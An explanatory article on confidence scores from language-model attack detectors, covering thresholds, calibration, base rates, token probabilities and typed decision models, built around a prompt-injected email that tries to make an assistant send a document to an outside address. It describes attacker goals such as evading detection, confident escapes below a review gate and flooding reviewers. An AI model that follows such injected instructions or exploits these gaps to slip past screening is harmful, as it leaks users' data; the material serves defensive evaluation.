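# Verbalized and logit-based confidence from language models used as security classifiers

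## What does a language model's confidence decide when it screens inputs for attacks?

Language models read text from strangers, such as incoming mail, web pages, product reviews and search results, and some of it contains instructions that the writer hopes a model will follow. An attack detector is a model that reads each input first and estimates whether it is an attack. The detector is often a language model itself, and the software around it uses its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to decide whether to block the input, let it through or send it to someone for review. The model may write that number in its answer (verbalized confidence), or a program may compute it from the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words (logit-based confidence).

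Suppose a person asks their email assistant to summarize and answer the messages that came in overnight. One looks like a routine follow-up from a supplier, but a paragraph in the middle contains instructions for the assistant to find a document elsewhere in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. A detector reads this message before the assistant does.

The paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text placed in an input so that a model follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) includes nearly the same case, in which an agent answering overnight emails shares its owner's bank statements. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid, and it usually comes from the user rather than a third party. Many detectors screen for both.

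An injected email can look like ordinary mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like an office message about a restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that systems which sort inputs into malicious and regular usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Detection is harder still because ordinary email is also full of instructions, such as requests to send figures by Wednesday.

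Developers can choose between two main kinds of detector. One is a small classifier trained only to detect attacks, such as Meta's widely used *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which also has a smaller version with 22 million parameters. It needs no prompt. It takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long email has to be split into segments, and it labels each segment benign or malicious based on a score. In the usage example in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant attack scores 1.000.

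The other kind is a judge, a general language model that a developer prompts with a description of what counts as an attack. Judges are slower than classifiers. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured a mean of 3.9 seconds per input for a GPT-5.5 judge and 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard 2. Judges can also be much better at catching attacks in email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to get malicious messages past the defenses of a simulated email assistant. When the organizers replayed the first-phase attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, text classifiers caught 60–68% of them and a judge caught 99.4%. Neither the classifiers nor the judge raised false alarms on a set of harmless synthetic emails. On other data, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*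 (2026) also found that several prompted general models outperformed both small classifiers and models fine-tuned for safety work.

A judge's performance depends heavily on its prompt, though. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with four prompts and got quite different results. The model caught 11% of indirect injections with the plainest prompt and 93% with one that cast it as a security analyst. But the security analyst prompt also made it flag 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, a standard benchmark, which is far too many for a working email assistant.

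### From a score to an action

OpenAI's Guardrails, a software library that adds checks around calls to a language model, uses the usual arrangement. In the sample configuration in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the developer chooses a model as the judge (gpt-4.1-mini is the default) and sets a confidence threshold of 0.7. The judge returns a verdict, flagged or not, and a confidence. In the sample result, the verdict is "flagged" with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold and so triggers the library's "tripwire".

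By default, a tripwire raises an error and stops the request. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a developer can suppress it and write other handling. That handling could include a rule that sends doubtful emails to a person. But if the check itself fails, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist, the library by default reports that no tripwire went off, according to OpenAI, and the email goes through unscreened.

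With a threshold of 0.7, the supplier's email is blocked at a confidence of 0.85 and delivered at 0.65. That threshold is a convention. Another edition of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* recommends starting at 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 if harmless but edgy prompts trigger the check too often, and lowering it toward 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It adds that smaller models will probably need higher thresholds because their confidence is noisier. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the judge's scores are usefully spread between 0.6 and 0.9, which they may not be. Lan and colleagues tuned their GPT-5.5 judge to prioritize avoiding missed attacks and arrived at a threshold of 0.0527. The judge missed no attacks in the calibration data and flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

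Many systems use two thresholds instead of one. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy published by TypeSafe AI, whose Jev is a typed decision model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Under that policy, the software sends an input to review when the probability of a hazard reaches 0.35 and blocks it at 0.70. A separate severity rating can turn a review into a block. The supplier's email, at 0.5, would go to a human reviewer. Lan and colleagues call the three outcomes allow, block and defer. A confidence number should be useful for deciding when to defer, because the software can't pick out the doubtful cases from a verdict alone.

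### Attack score and certainty

"Confidence" has two meanings here, and confusing them causes mistakes. The attack score is the detector's estimated probability that the input is an attack. Certainty is the probability the detector assigns to its chosen verdict. With two possible verdicts and a cutoff at one half, certainty is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the attack score. For example, an email with an attack score of 0.02 gets the verdict "harmless" with a certainty of 0.98.

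OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* defines its confidence as the confidence "that the action is misaligned", so the number is an attack score. Its sample result pairs a verdict of "not flagged" with a confidence of 0.1. The company's jailbreak check describes its number only as a confidence score for the detection, so a judge could return 0.95 with a verdict of "harmless" to mean that it is 95% sure of that verdict. Code that checked only whether the number exceeded 0.7 would then block a harmless email.

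Someone who writes an injected email wants it to get a low attack score, which amounts to high certainty in the wrong verdict. This limits a common safety measure, the confidence gate, which sends a decision to review when the detector's certainty falls below some level. A gate catches an attack scored at 0.4 but not one scored at 0.01, because harmless mail gets 0.01 too. Such confident misses can be typical. In tests by Lan and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 attacks at the default cutoff of 0.5, and their mean attack score was 0.0107, equivalent to an average certainty of 98.9% that they were harmless.

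Li and colleagues include confidence in their list of attacker goals. In evasion, an input the judge would have blocked now passes. In a confident escape, the judge's verdict moves toward passing the input while its reported confidence is still at least 0.7, so a gate set at that level doesn't send the input to a human. An attacker can also target the human reviewers by pushing ordinary traffic into the uncertain range, which fills their queue with harmless messages. These attacks need different fixes, so a single success rate would hide which fix is needed.

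### Ranking and calibration

A detector computes its score from logits, which are raw numbers with no fixed range, one for each option. In a small classifier, z is the logit for "attack" minus the logit for "harmless", and the attack score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −4.5 gives 0.011, which is about the average score Prompt Guard 2 gave to the attacks it missed. A judge has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and applying the same formula to the tokens for its two verdicts gives a comparable probability. A number that the judge writes out doesn't come from this formula, which is one reason the method of getting the confidence matters.

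At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but cannot increase it. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

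AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is about their values. A detector is calibrated if, among the emails it scores at 0.8, about 80% really are attacks. Three measures are common:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the inputs into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. Lan and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.
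- The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the attack score and y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input.
- Log loss is the mean of −ln p over attacks and −ln(1 − p) over harmless inputs.

Lower is better on all of them, but they can rank detectors differently even in a toy case. Suppose ten emails arrive, two of which are attacks, and three detectors score the emails as follows.

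| Detector | Scores of the two attacks | Score of each harmless email | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Log loss | Attacks blocked at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.469 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 of 2 |
| C | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 1 of 2 |

Detector A ranks the emails perfectly but is badly calibrated. It scores both attacks 0.40 and every harmless email 0.30, so a threshold of 0.35 would separate them without a mistake. Perfectly calibrated scores for these two groups would be 1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.36. At the conventional threshold of 0.7, Detector A blocks nothing. Detector B gives every email a score of 0.2, the fraction of the mail that is hostile, so it has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish attacks from harmless emails.

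Detector C has the best Brier score and does fine on the other metrics, but it is the only detector with a confident miss. Suppose each detector's verdicts go through a gate that sends any with certainty below 0.65 to review. Detector A passes the eight harmless emails (certainty 0.70) and sends only the two attacks (certainty 0.60) to review, which is the best possible result. Detector C sends nothing to review and delivers an attack that it is 99% certain is harmless. Log loss penalizes this miss more heavily, adding 4.6 to the sum compared with 0.9 for an attack scored at 0.40. But the eight easy harmless emails dilute the penalty, so detectors A and C have almost the same average. An average over a whole test set can hide the errors that matter most to security, and pooled ECE has further problems when the attacks change.

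Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also distinguish ranking quality from the quality of allow-or-block decisions. They warn that a badly calibrated detector can rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below a strict threshold. Common tools mostly don't measure calibration. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* reports precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks), recall, their combination (F1), AUROC, and precision at fixed levels of recall. None of these measures whether a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to roughly a 70% chance of an attack.

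### Rare attacks and false alarms

Toy examples in which 20% of emails are attacks make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be on real mail, where attacks are much rarer. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 emails are attacks, and that the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 8 attacks but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails, so about 93% of its alarms are false.

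Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99.0% here, which is lower than the 99.9% a detector would get by never flagging anything.

The general formula, with π for the share of attacks, is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

With attacks this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would only raise precision from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 80%, would raise it to 44%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same argument applies to email assistants.

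Results for current detectors are much like those in the example above. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) takes a fine-tuned classifier with a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack and calculates that its precision would fall to 0.070 at one in a thousand, the rate in that example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raises 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879. The make-up of the harmless cases matters about as much as the rarity of attacks. That detector's precision is 0.117 when the harmless cases are ordinary and 0.039 when they are all hard, so a precision figure is close to meaningless without a description of the harmless data.

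For these reasons researchers often report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. AUROC is a poor substitute because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of a person's mail. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on Meta's private benchmark but caught only 21.2% of attacks at 1% false positives. The second version's AUROC is only 0.011 higher, at 0.998, but it catches 97.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate, more than four times as many.

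In OpenAI's own tests of its default jailbreak judge, on a sample that was half attacks, gpt-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.928 but a recall of zero at a 1% false positive rate. Its precision at 90% recall was 0.968, which in this sample implies a false positive rate of about 3%. In the stream of 10,000 emails, the threshold for 90% recall would produce roughly 300 false alarms for 9 attacks caught, while any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless conversations would catch no attacks. This is probably because the judge keeps writing the same few round numbers and gives its highest score to more than 1% of harmless conversations, so no threshold can separate those conversations from the attacks. The larger gpt-4.1 had a recall of 1.000 on the same test, so the weakness comes from the smaller model rather than the method itself.

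A recall of zero at a strict false positive limit can reflect too few harmless test examples rather than a weak classifier. OpenAI also lists a recall of zero at 1% false positives for gpt-4.1-mini in its prompt injection check, alongside an AUROC of 0.9865. That benchmark has only 97 harmless examples, so a single false alarm produces a false positive rate of 1.03%, which exceeds the limit. An older edition of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, with 500 harmless examples out of 1,000, lists the same model's recall at that limit as 0.986. The test data also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but recall at 1% false positives depends on the 1% of harmless inputs that look most like attacks, and measuring it reliably requires many harmless examples.

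Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. Someone who gets 50 emails a day would see at least one false alarm on about two days in five, if the errors are independent, but a real attack only about once every three weeks, if one email in a thousand is an attack. In an automated assistant, a false alarm can stop a whole task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the tool outputs that agents read during benchmark tasks, and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any harmless output. The classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the outputs, which blocked 69% of the tasks. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed.

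Liu also reports recall at a 1% false positive rate, and notes that even this slightly favors the detectors, because the thresholds were set on the same harmless texts used in the test. An email assistant has to use a threshold set before the mail arrives.

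## How is a confidence number obtained from the model?

A judge that outputs only "attack" or "harmless" doesn't provide a number to compare with a threshold. To get one, developers commonly ask the judge to write its confidence, read the probability of the verdict from the model's token scores, ask the same question several times and count the answers, or switch to a model built to return probabilities. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and they can give different numbers for the same email.

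### A number in the answer

Verbalized confidence takes the least work. The judge's prompt asks for a verdict followed by a number from 0 to 100, and a program divides the number in the reply by 100. For the supplier's email with the injected paragraph, the judge might write "attack, 95%", which becomes an attack score of 0.95. If the judge writes "harmless, 95%", the attack score is 0.05, provided the prompt asked for confidence in the verdict.

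*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares this method with several others and also tests a variant called top-2 verbalization, in which the model writes its two best guesses and a probability for each. When there are only two possible verdicts, "attack" always gets its own number, so nobody can mistake the model's certainty in its verdict for the attack score. If the two numbers don't add up to 100, the program can divide each by their sum.

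The main attraction of verbalized confidence is that any model that returns text can provide it. It also needs few extra tokens. Counting both input and output, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that verbalized confidence used 1.7 times as many tokens as a verdict alone, and top-2 verbalization 2.3 times as many. These multiples were large because the inputs were short, such as sentences from movie reviews, so a slightly longer prompt and a few extra digits added a large share to the total. With a long email, the multiple would be much closer to 1.

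The weakness of a verbalized confidence number is that the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and it tends to produce some numbers more than others. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) points out that a model's readiness to write "90% confident" doesn't establish a 90% chance that it is right.

### The probability of the verdict token

Label-token probability uses the model's logits at the point where the verdict is due. *GLiDE* (2026) explains how to set this up for any question with a fixed list of answers. Adapted to email, the steps are:

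1. Put the email, the question and the allowed verdicts into one prompt, and give each verdict a code that is a single token, such as A for "attack" and B for "harmless".
2. End the prompt with the start of an answer, such as "Answer: (", so that the code is the natural next token.
3. Run the model once and read the logits of the two codes.
4. Apply the softmax function to those two logits, which means raising e to the power of each and dividing by the sum.

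If the logit is 2.0 for "attack" and 0.5 for "harmless", the attack score is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score.

Restricting the softmax to the allowed verdicts can change what happens to the email. A general model gives some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts, so the probabilities of the allowed answers usually add up to less than 1, as *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) notes. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "attack", 0.13 to "harmless" and 0.27 to everything else. The raw probability of "attack" is below a threshold of 0.7, but the normalized one, 0.60 / 0.73 = 0.82, is above it. Papers don't all use the same version. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the raw probability of the predicted label. Normalizing seems better for a detector with two verdicts, but it hides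 the 0.27. A developer should probably record that leftover probability too, because a large value suggests that the model was about to write something other than a verdict.

Interfaces usually return log probabilities instead of logits. Raising e to the log probability gives the probability, so −0.05 corresponds to about 95%, −0.69 to 50% and −2.30 to 10%. The documentation for GEPA, a library for optimizing prompts, includes these conversions and a warning that the results are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, since models are often overconfident.

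The method adds no tokens to a bare verdict, so it is the cheapest of the four for someone who already runs a judge. A developer can read every logit from an open model, but can get them from a hosted model only if the provider returns them. Merdjanovska and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI's interface has a setting for log probabilities, although the same researchers say it doesn't return them, so it is worth checking the particular model.

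### What can go wrong when reading tokens

One verdict word can correspond to several tokens. Many tokenizers, for example, treat "attack", "Attack" and "attack" with a leading space as three separate tokens. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40, and gives "harmless" 0.20 in a single spelling. The program blocks emails at a threshold of 0.7. If it counts only the version with the space, it computes 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and delivers the email. Adding the probabilities of all three spellings first gives 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76, so the program blocks it.

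Some labels take more than one token. If a tokenizer splits "harmful" and "harmless" after "harm", the first token doesn't distinguish the two labels, so the program has to read the second. When labels differ in length, the program also needs a way to combine the token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole label. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead average the log probabilities, which gives a higher value. For a label whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 1.0, the product is 0.50, while the average corresponds to 0.71. Using one-letter codes as labels avoids both problems.

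Codes don't help when the interface returns only the few most likely tokens and one of the verdicts isn't among them. Suppose it returns five tokens, with "attack" at 0.97, the fifth token at 0.002, and "harmless" missing. The probability of "harmless" can't be above 0.002, so the attack score lies between 0.998 and 1, which is precise enough for almost any purpose. A program that fills in zero for the missing verdict gets a score of exactly 1, which does little harm here.

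Filling in zero for a missing verdict does more harm when that verdict is "attack", because the email then gets an attack score of exactly 0. Every other email with the same gap also gets 0, so an injected email that the model rated at 0.001 becomes indistinguishable from a newsletter it rated at 0.000001. The original probabilities might still have ranked attacks that the detector confidently missed above ordinary mail. One way to avoid relying on a short list of the most probable answers is to compute the probability of each allowed answer directly. *Why predict probabilities?* describes how the software library cappr does this, returning a probability for every completion the developer supplies. This generally requires a model that the developer runs, or an interface that can score text the model didn't generate.

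Token probabilities can also become less informative when a judge reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Merdjanovska and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each method's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the open model Qwen3-32B, token probability scored 0.623 without reasoning and 0.529 with it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Verbalized confidence stayed about the same, at 0.661 without reasoning and 0.659 with it. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the verdict, so the verdict token has a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was good or bad. Turning on reasoning to make a judge more accurate may therefore remove most of the information in its token probabilities.

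### Counting repeated answers

In sampling agreement, a program sends the same prompt several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary, and counts the verdicts. If 9 of 10 answers for the supplier's email are "attack", the attack score is 0.9. This method needs neither logits nor a confidence number written by the model.

The model divides its logits by the temperature before it draws a token, so the score depends on the temperature the developer sets. When the judge answers directly, with logits of 2.0 for "attack" and 0.5 for the alternative, it writes "attack" about 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, 95% at 0.5 and 68% at 2. A count of 9 out of 10 is common at a temperature of 1 and would occur about 30% of the time.

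Sampling several answers requires a full run of the judge for each one. Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled four answers at a temperature of 1 and measured four times the tokens of a bare verdict. This overhead grows with the length of the email, unlike that of a written number, though the runs can happen in parallel. The scores are also coarse, because ten answers allow only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and four answers allow only five. A hybrid method asks for a written confidence in each of the four answers and takes the mean, which gives a finer scale but uses 6.8 times the tokens.

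The supplier's email has three attack scores: 0.82 from the logits, 0.95 from the written number and 0.90 from the count. At a threshold of 0.7, the software blocks the email whichever score it uses. At 0.85 it lets the email through if it uses the logit score, and at 0.92 it blocks the email only if it uses the written number. A threshold tuned with one method can't be carried over to another, even when the judge, the prompt and the email are the same.

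### Models built to return probabilities

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began selling models that return probabilities instead of generating text. TypeSafe AI's Jev came first, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in October. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a state, meaning the text or data to be judged, and questions whose possible answers the caller lists in the request. The model returns a probability for every listed answer and may add a separate confidence score. An ordinary classifier also returns probabilities, but only for labels fixed in training, while a typed decision model can take new labels with each request.

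The services offer roughly the same three types of question. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* calls them Choice (pick one option from a list), Score (place the state on a scale of described levels) and Noul (is this statement true?). For the supplier's email, the state is the message, and a Noul question might ask whether it contains instructions meant for an AI assistant. The reply is one number between 0 and 1, which can be used directly as the attack score. OpenAI's version uses a predicate instead of a Noul and accepts up to 400 questions per request, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

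Inside, the open versions do something close to the four-step token reading above. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of such models, writes the general form as

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T),

where z_j is the model's score for option j, T is a temperature, and the sum runs over the options in the request. The score can come from different places. *Decision Models* (2026) describes one system, StartLux Instant, that takes it from the logits of option tokens, and another, Clef, that adds a separate component to score the options from the model's internal states. Since the provider reads the scores before they leave the model, the caller never has to deal with alternative spellings or truncated lists. The softmax covers only the listed options, so there is no leftover probability either.

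The same design makes the model fast. A model that writes its answer runs once per token, while *this-that-model-1.0* runs once in total and reads each answer from a reserved position in the prompt. It never writes an answer into the prompt, so the answer to one question can't influence the next. This suits a detector built on several questions about the same email. TypeSafe AI recommends breaking a broad judgment into narrow questions and combining the results in code. A developer could ask separately whether the email gives instructions to software and whether it asks for a document to go to an outside address. If each answer came back as 0.8, the developer could multiply them to get a 0.64 probability that both are true only if the two were independent, and in an injected email they plainly aren't.

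How Jev works is less certain, because TypeSafe AI hasn't published its research. Hume sent it 10,000 requests and inferred that it reads probabilities from the internal representations of a pretrained language model, and that its makers trained those probabilities against outcomes. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and trained it further to score answer options in a single pass. In Microsoft's comparison on 36 benchmarks, the resulting model was the most accurate and ran 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service built with GPT-6 Luna that answers up to ten times faster than the same model does when it writes text.

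These services are also cheap. Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives prices of 4.2 cents per million input tokens for Jev and 10 cents for OpenAI's service, with no charge for output. Screening 10,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each would cost 42 cents with Jev and a dollar with OpenAI's service. *微软推出 Microsoft-Decision-1 决策模型，基于 Qwen3.5-9B* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Microsoft charges the same as TypeSafe AI. It also says that Microsoft tested the model with 5,250 requests from 11 safety benchmarks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and that the model blocked malicious behavior effectively while remaining usable. The report gives no recall or false positive rate.

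### Reading a typed reply

For Choice and Score questions, Jev returns a field named "confidence" along with the probabilities. This field probably measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is different from both the attack score and the certainty. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide to Jev, reproduces a sample reply in which the options for routing a customer's message have probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001, and the confidence is 0.596. A common measure of a distribution's concentration, one minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum possible entropy, gives 0.594 for these rounded figures, so Jev probably uses a similar formula.

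If that formula is right, a Choice question that gives "attack" a probability of 0.82 and "harmless" 0.18 returns a confidence of about 0.3. A confidence gate that sends everything below 0.7 to review would hold this email, even if the threshold was meant for probabilities and 0.82 should have passed. The confidence wouldn't reach 0.7 until the probability of one verdict reached about 0.95. A Noul question returns only the probability, so it is the safer choice for a yes-or-no detector.

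Score questions can mislead in a different way, because they return the probability-weighted average of the levels and not the most likely level. In the same sample reply, a customer's frustration is 1.035 on a scale where 0 is calm, 1 is unhappy but polite and 2 is furious. Most of the probability may well be on 1, but an even split between calm and furious would give almost the same number. If a rating of attack severity is split evenly between "none" and "severe", someone should look at the case, but the split is visible in the separate level probabilities and not in the average.

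The wording of the options can also change the probabilities. The caller gives each option a name and a definition, and *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found in experiments that the model can follow the name when the two conflict. A caller who names an option "suspicious" but defines it narrowly, as text that tries to command an assistant, may therefore get a probability that the text is suspicious in general.

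The type of question can also affect the confidence number. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) put the same problems to models as yes-or-no questions and as choices and got probabilities that disagreed. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. One check is to ask a yes-or-no question about every option and see whether the probabilities add up to 1, but using that sum to decide which question type to trust brought no detectable improvement over always using the yes-or-no type. A single reply can't reveal the error, because a bad probability is still a well-formed number between 0 and 1.

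### Eight values where there could be a hundred

A judge asked for a number from 0 to 100 uses very few of the 101 possible values. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label 872 movie review sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset, as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers were 95. On three other datasets, covering finer grades of sentiment, the topics of questions and the relevance of products to searches, it used 11 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers clustered in the same way, and reasoning didn't eliminate the clustering in either model. A scale of 0 to 9 made it worse, with only seven values used on SST-2.

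None of these tasks is attack detection, but suppose a judge used the same eight numbers to score emails as attacks. Thresholds of 0.76 and 0.85 would flag the same emails, because no email would score between them. If the scores were distributed as on SST-2, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 would release more than half of all the emails.

A confidence gate is also limited to the available thresholds, which can be far apart. On SST-2, setting aside the 205 least confident answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which set aside 345 answers and gave 98.7%. A human reviewer would have to check 140 more answers because the first threshold fell 0.1 percentage points short.

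Sparse scores also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share that the gate has rejected. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the gate has rejected everything. A method with eight distinct scores produces only a handful of points, so the area depends on how one interpolates between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next actual threshold.

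As an extreme case, suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and always writes 95% as its confidence. Any threshold then keeps either all of its answers or none, so the confidence carries no information. Stepwise interpolation gives an area of 0.70, equal to the judge's accuracy. Linear interpolation draws a line from 0.70 up to 1 and gives 0.85, because it includes accuracies above 0.70 that no threshold can achieve.

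The real results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, show the same inflation.

| Method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of scores on the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement (4 answers) | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Top-2 verbalization | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Mean of 4 verbalized confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
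| Label-token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Switching from linear to stepwise interpolation moves sampling agreement from first place to last and the mean of several written numbers from fourth to first. The score for label-token probability doesn't change, because label-token probability takes so many distinct values that the lines and the steps coincide. Random confidence scores get 0.652 under the stepwise rule, so four-answer agreement is only slightly better than random on these tasks. Stepwise interpolation is the right choice for a gate, because a gate can only use thresholds that exist. Many published comparisons use the linear rule, apparently because it is the default in a popular software library's general function for computing areas.

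AUROC has a related problem when a judge gives only a few distinct scores. Counting ties as half is equivalent to drawing straight lines between the points of the ROC curve, so the judge gets credit for operating points it could reach only by choosing at random among tied emails. This probably inflated the AUROC of OpenAI's default jailbreak judge.

### Weighting the digits

A written score of 95 leaves out the probabilities the model gave to other scores. Suppose that for one email the model had a 60% chance of writing 95, a 30% chance of writing 90 and a 10% chance of writing 80. The weighted average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 92. For another email, the chances might be 98% for 95 and 2% for 90, which gives an average of 94.9. If the model writes 95 for both emails, the second still has the higher average.

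Merdjanovska and colleagues call this verbalization logprobs. Their models write numbers one digit at a time, so they apply the weights to digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

In the first example, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, which contributes 89. The interface reports probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit the model actually wrote. After a 9, the units digit is 5 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which contributes 3.3. The total is 92.3, compared with the exact value of 92. Computing the exact value would require running the model again for each possible tens digit, but the error is small because the tens digit contributes most of the total. The formula cannot produce 100, so a program must handle that answer separately. If the tokenizer stores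 whole numbers as single tokens, the simpler average over numbers applies instead.

The method produced 630 distinct confidence values on SST-2, up from eight, and between 1,466 and 2,227 on the other datasets. Its stepwise area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) was 0.736, which is 2.3 points higher than plain verbalized confidence, and it used no extra tokens. It matched the mean of four written numbers with a quarter of the computation. On SST-2, reaching 98% accuracy required setting aside 28.1% of answers, down from 39.7%.

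Digit weighting hardly changed calibration, though. ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234, while top-2 verbalization reached 0.202 and had a better AUROC. Digit weighting gives a finer scale and a somewhat better ranking, but numbers that were too high stay about as high. The evidence comes from one model, since the researchers had no token probabilities for Claude. Digit weighting needs those probabilities, so it is unavailable to the many developers who rely on written confidence because their provider doesn't return them.

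### The methods side by side

Token costs in this table are multiples of a bare verdict on the short texts that Merdjanovska and colleagues used.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Resolution | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text output | 1.7× | About a dozen values | Bunches on a few round numbers; may mean certainty or attack score |
| Digit-weighted confidence | Token probabilities | 1.7× | Hundreds of values or more | Depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers; barely improves calibration |
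| Label-token probability | Logits or token probabilities | 1.0× | Nearly continuous | Several spellings of a label; verdicts missing from short lists; weak after reasoning |
| Sampling agreement | Text output and a temperature setting | n× for n answers | n + 1 values | Coarse; changes with temperature |
| Typed decision model | A hosted service or an open model | One pass; 4.2 to 10 cents per million input tokens for hosted services | Nearly continuous | Changes with question type and option names; "confidence" field differs from certainty |

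## Do verbalized confidence and token probability measure the same thing?

For the supplier's email, the judge wrote a confidence of 95%, while the logits of its verdict gave 82%. The written number may be a noisy copy of the token probability, in which case a developer who can read logits has little reason to ask for it. If it measures something else, it could help catch attacks that the judge confidently labels harmless. A judge might give the "harmless" token a probability near 1 but still write a low confidence when it reconsiders the verdict.

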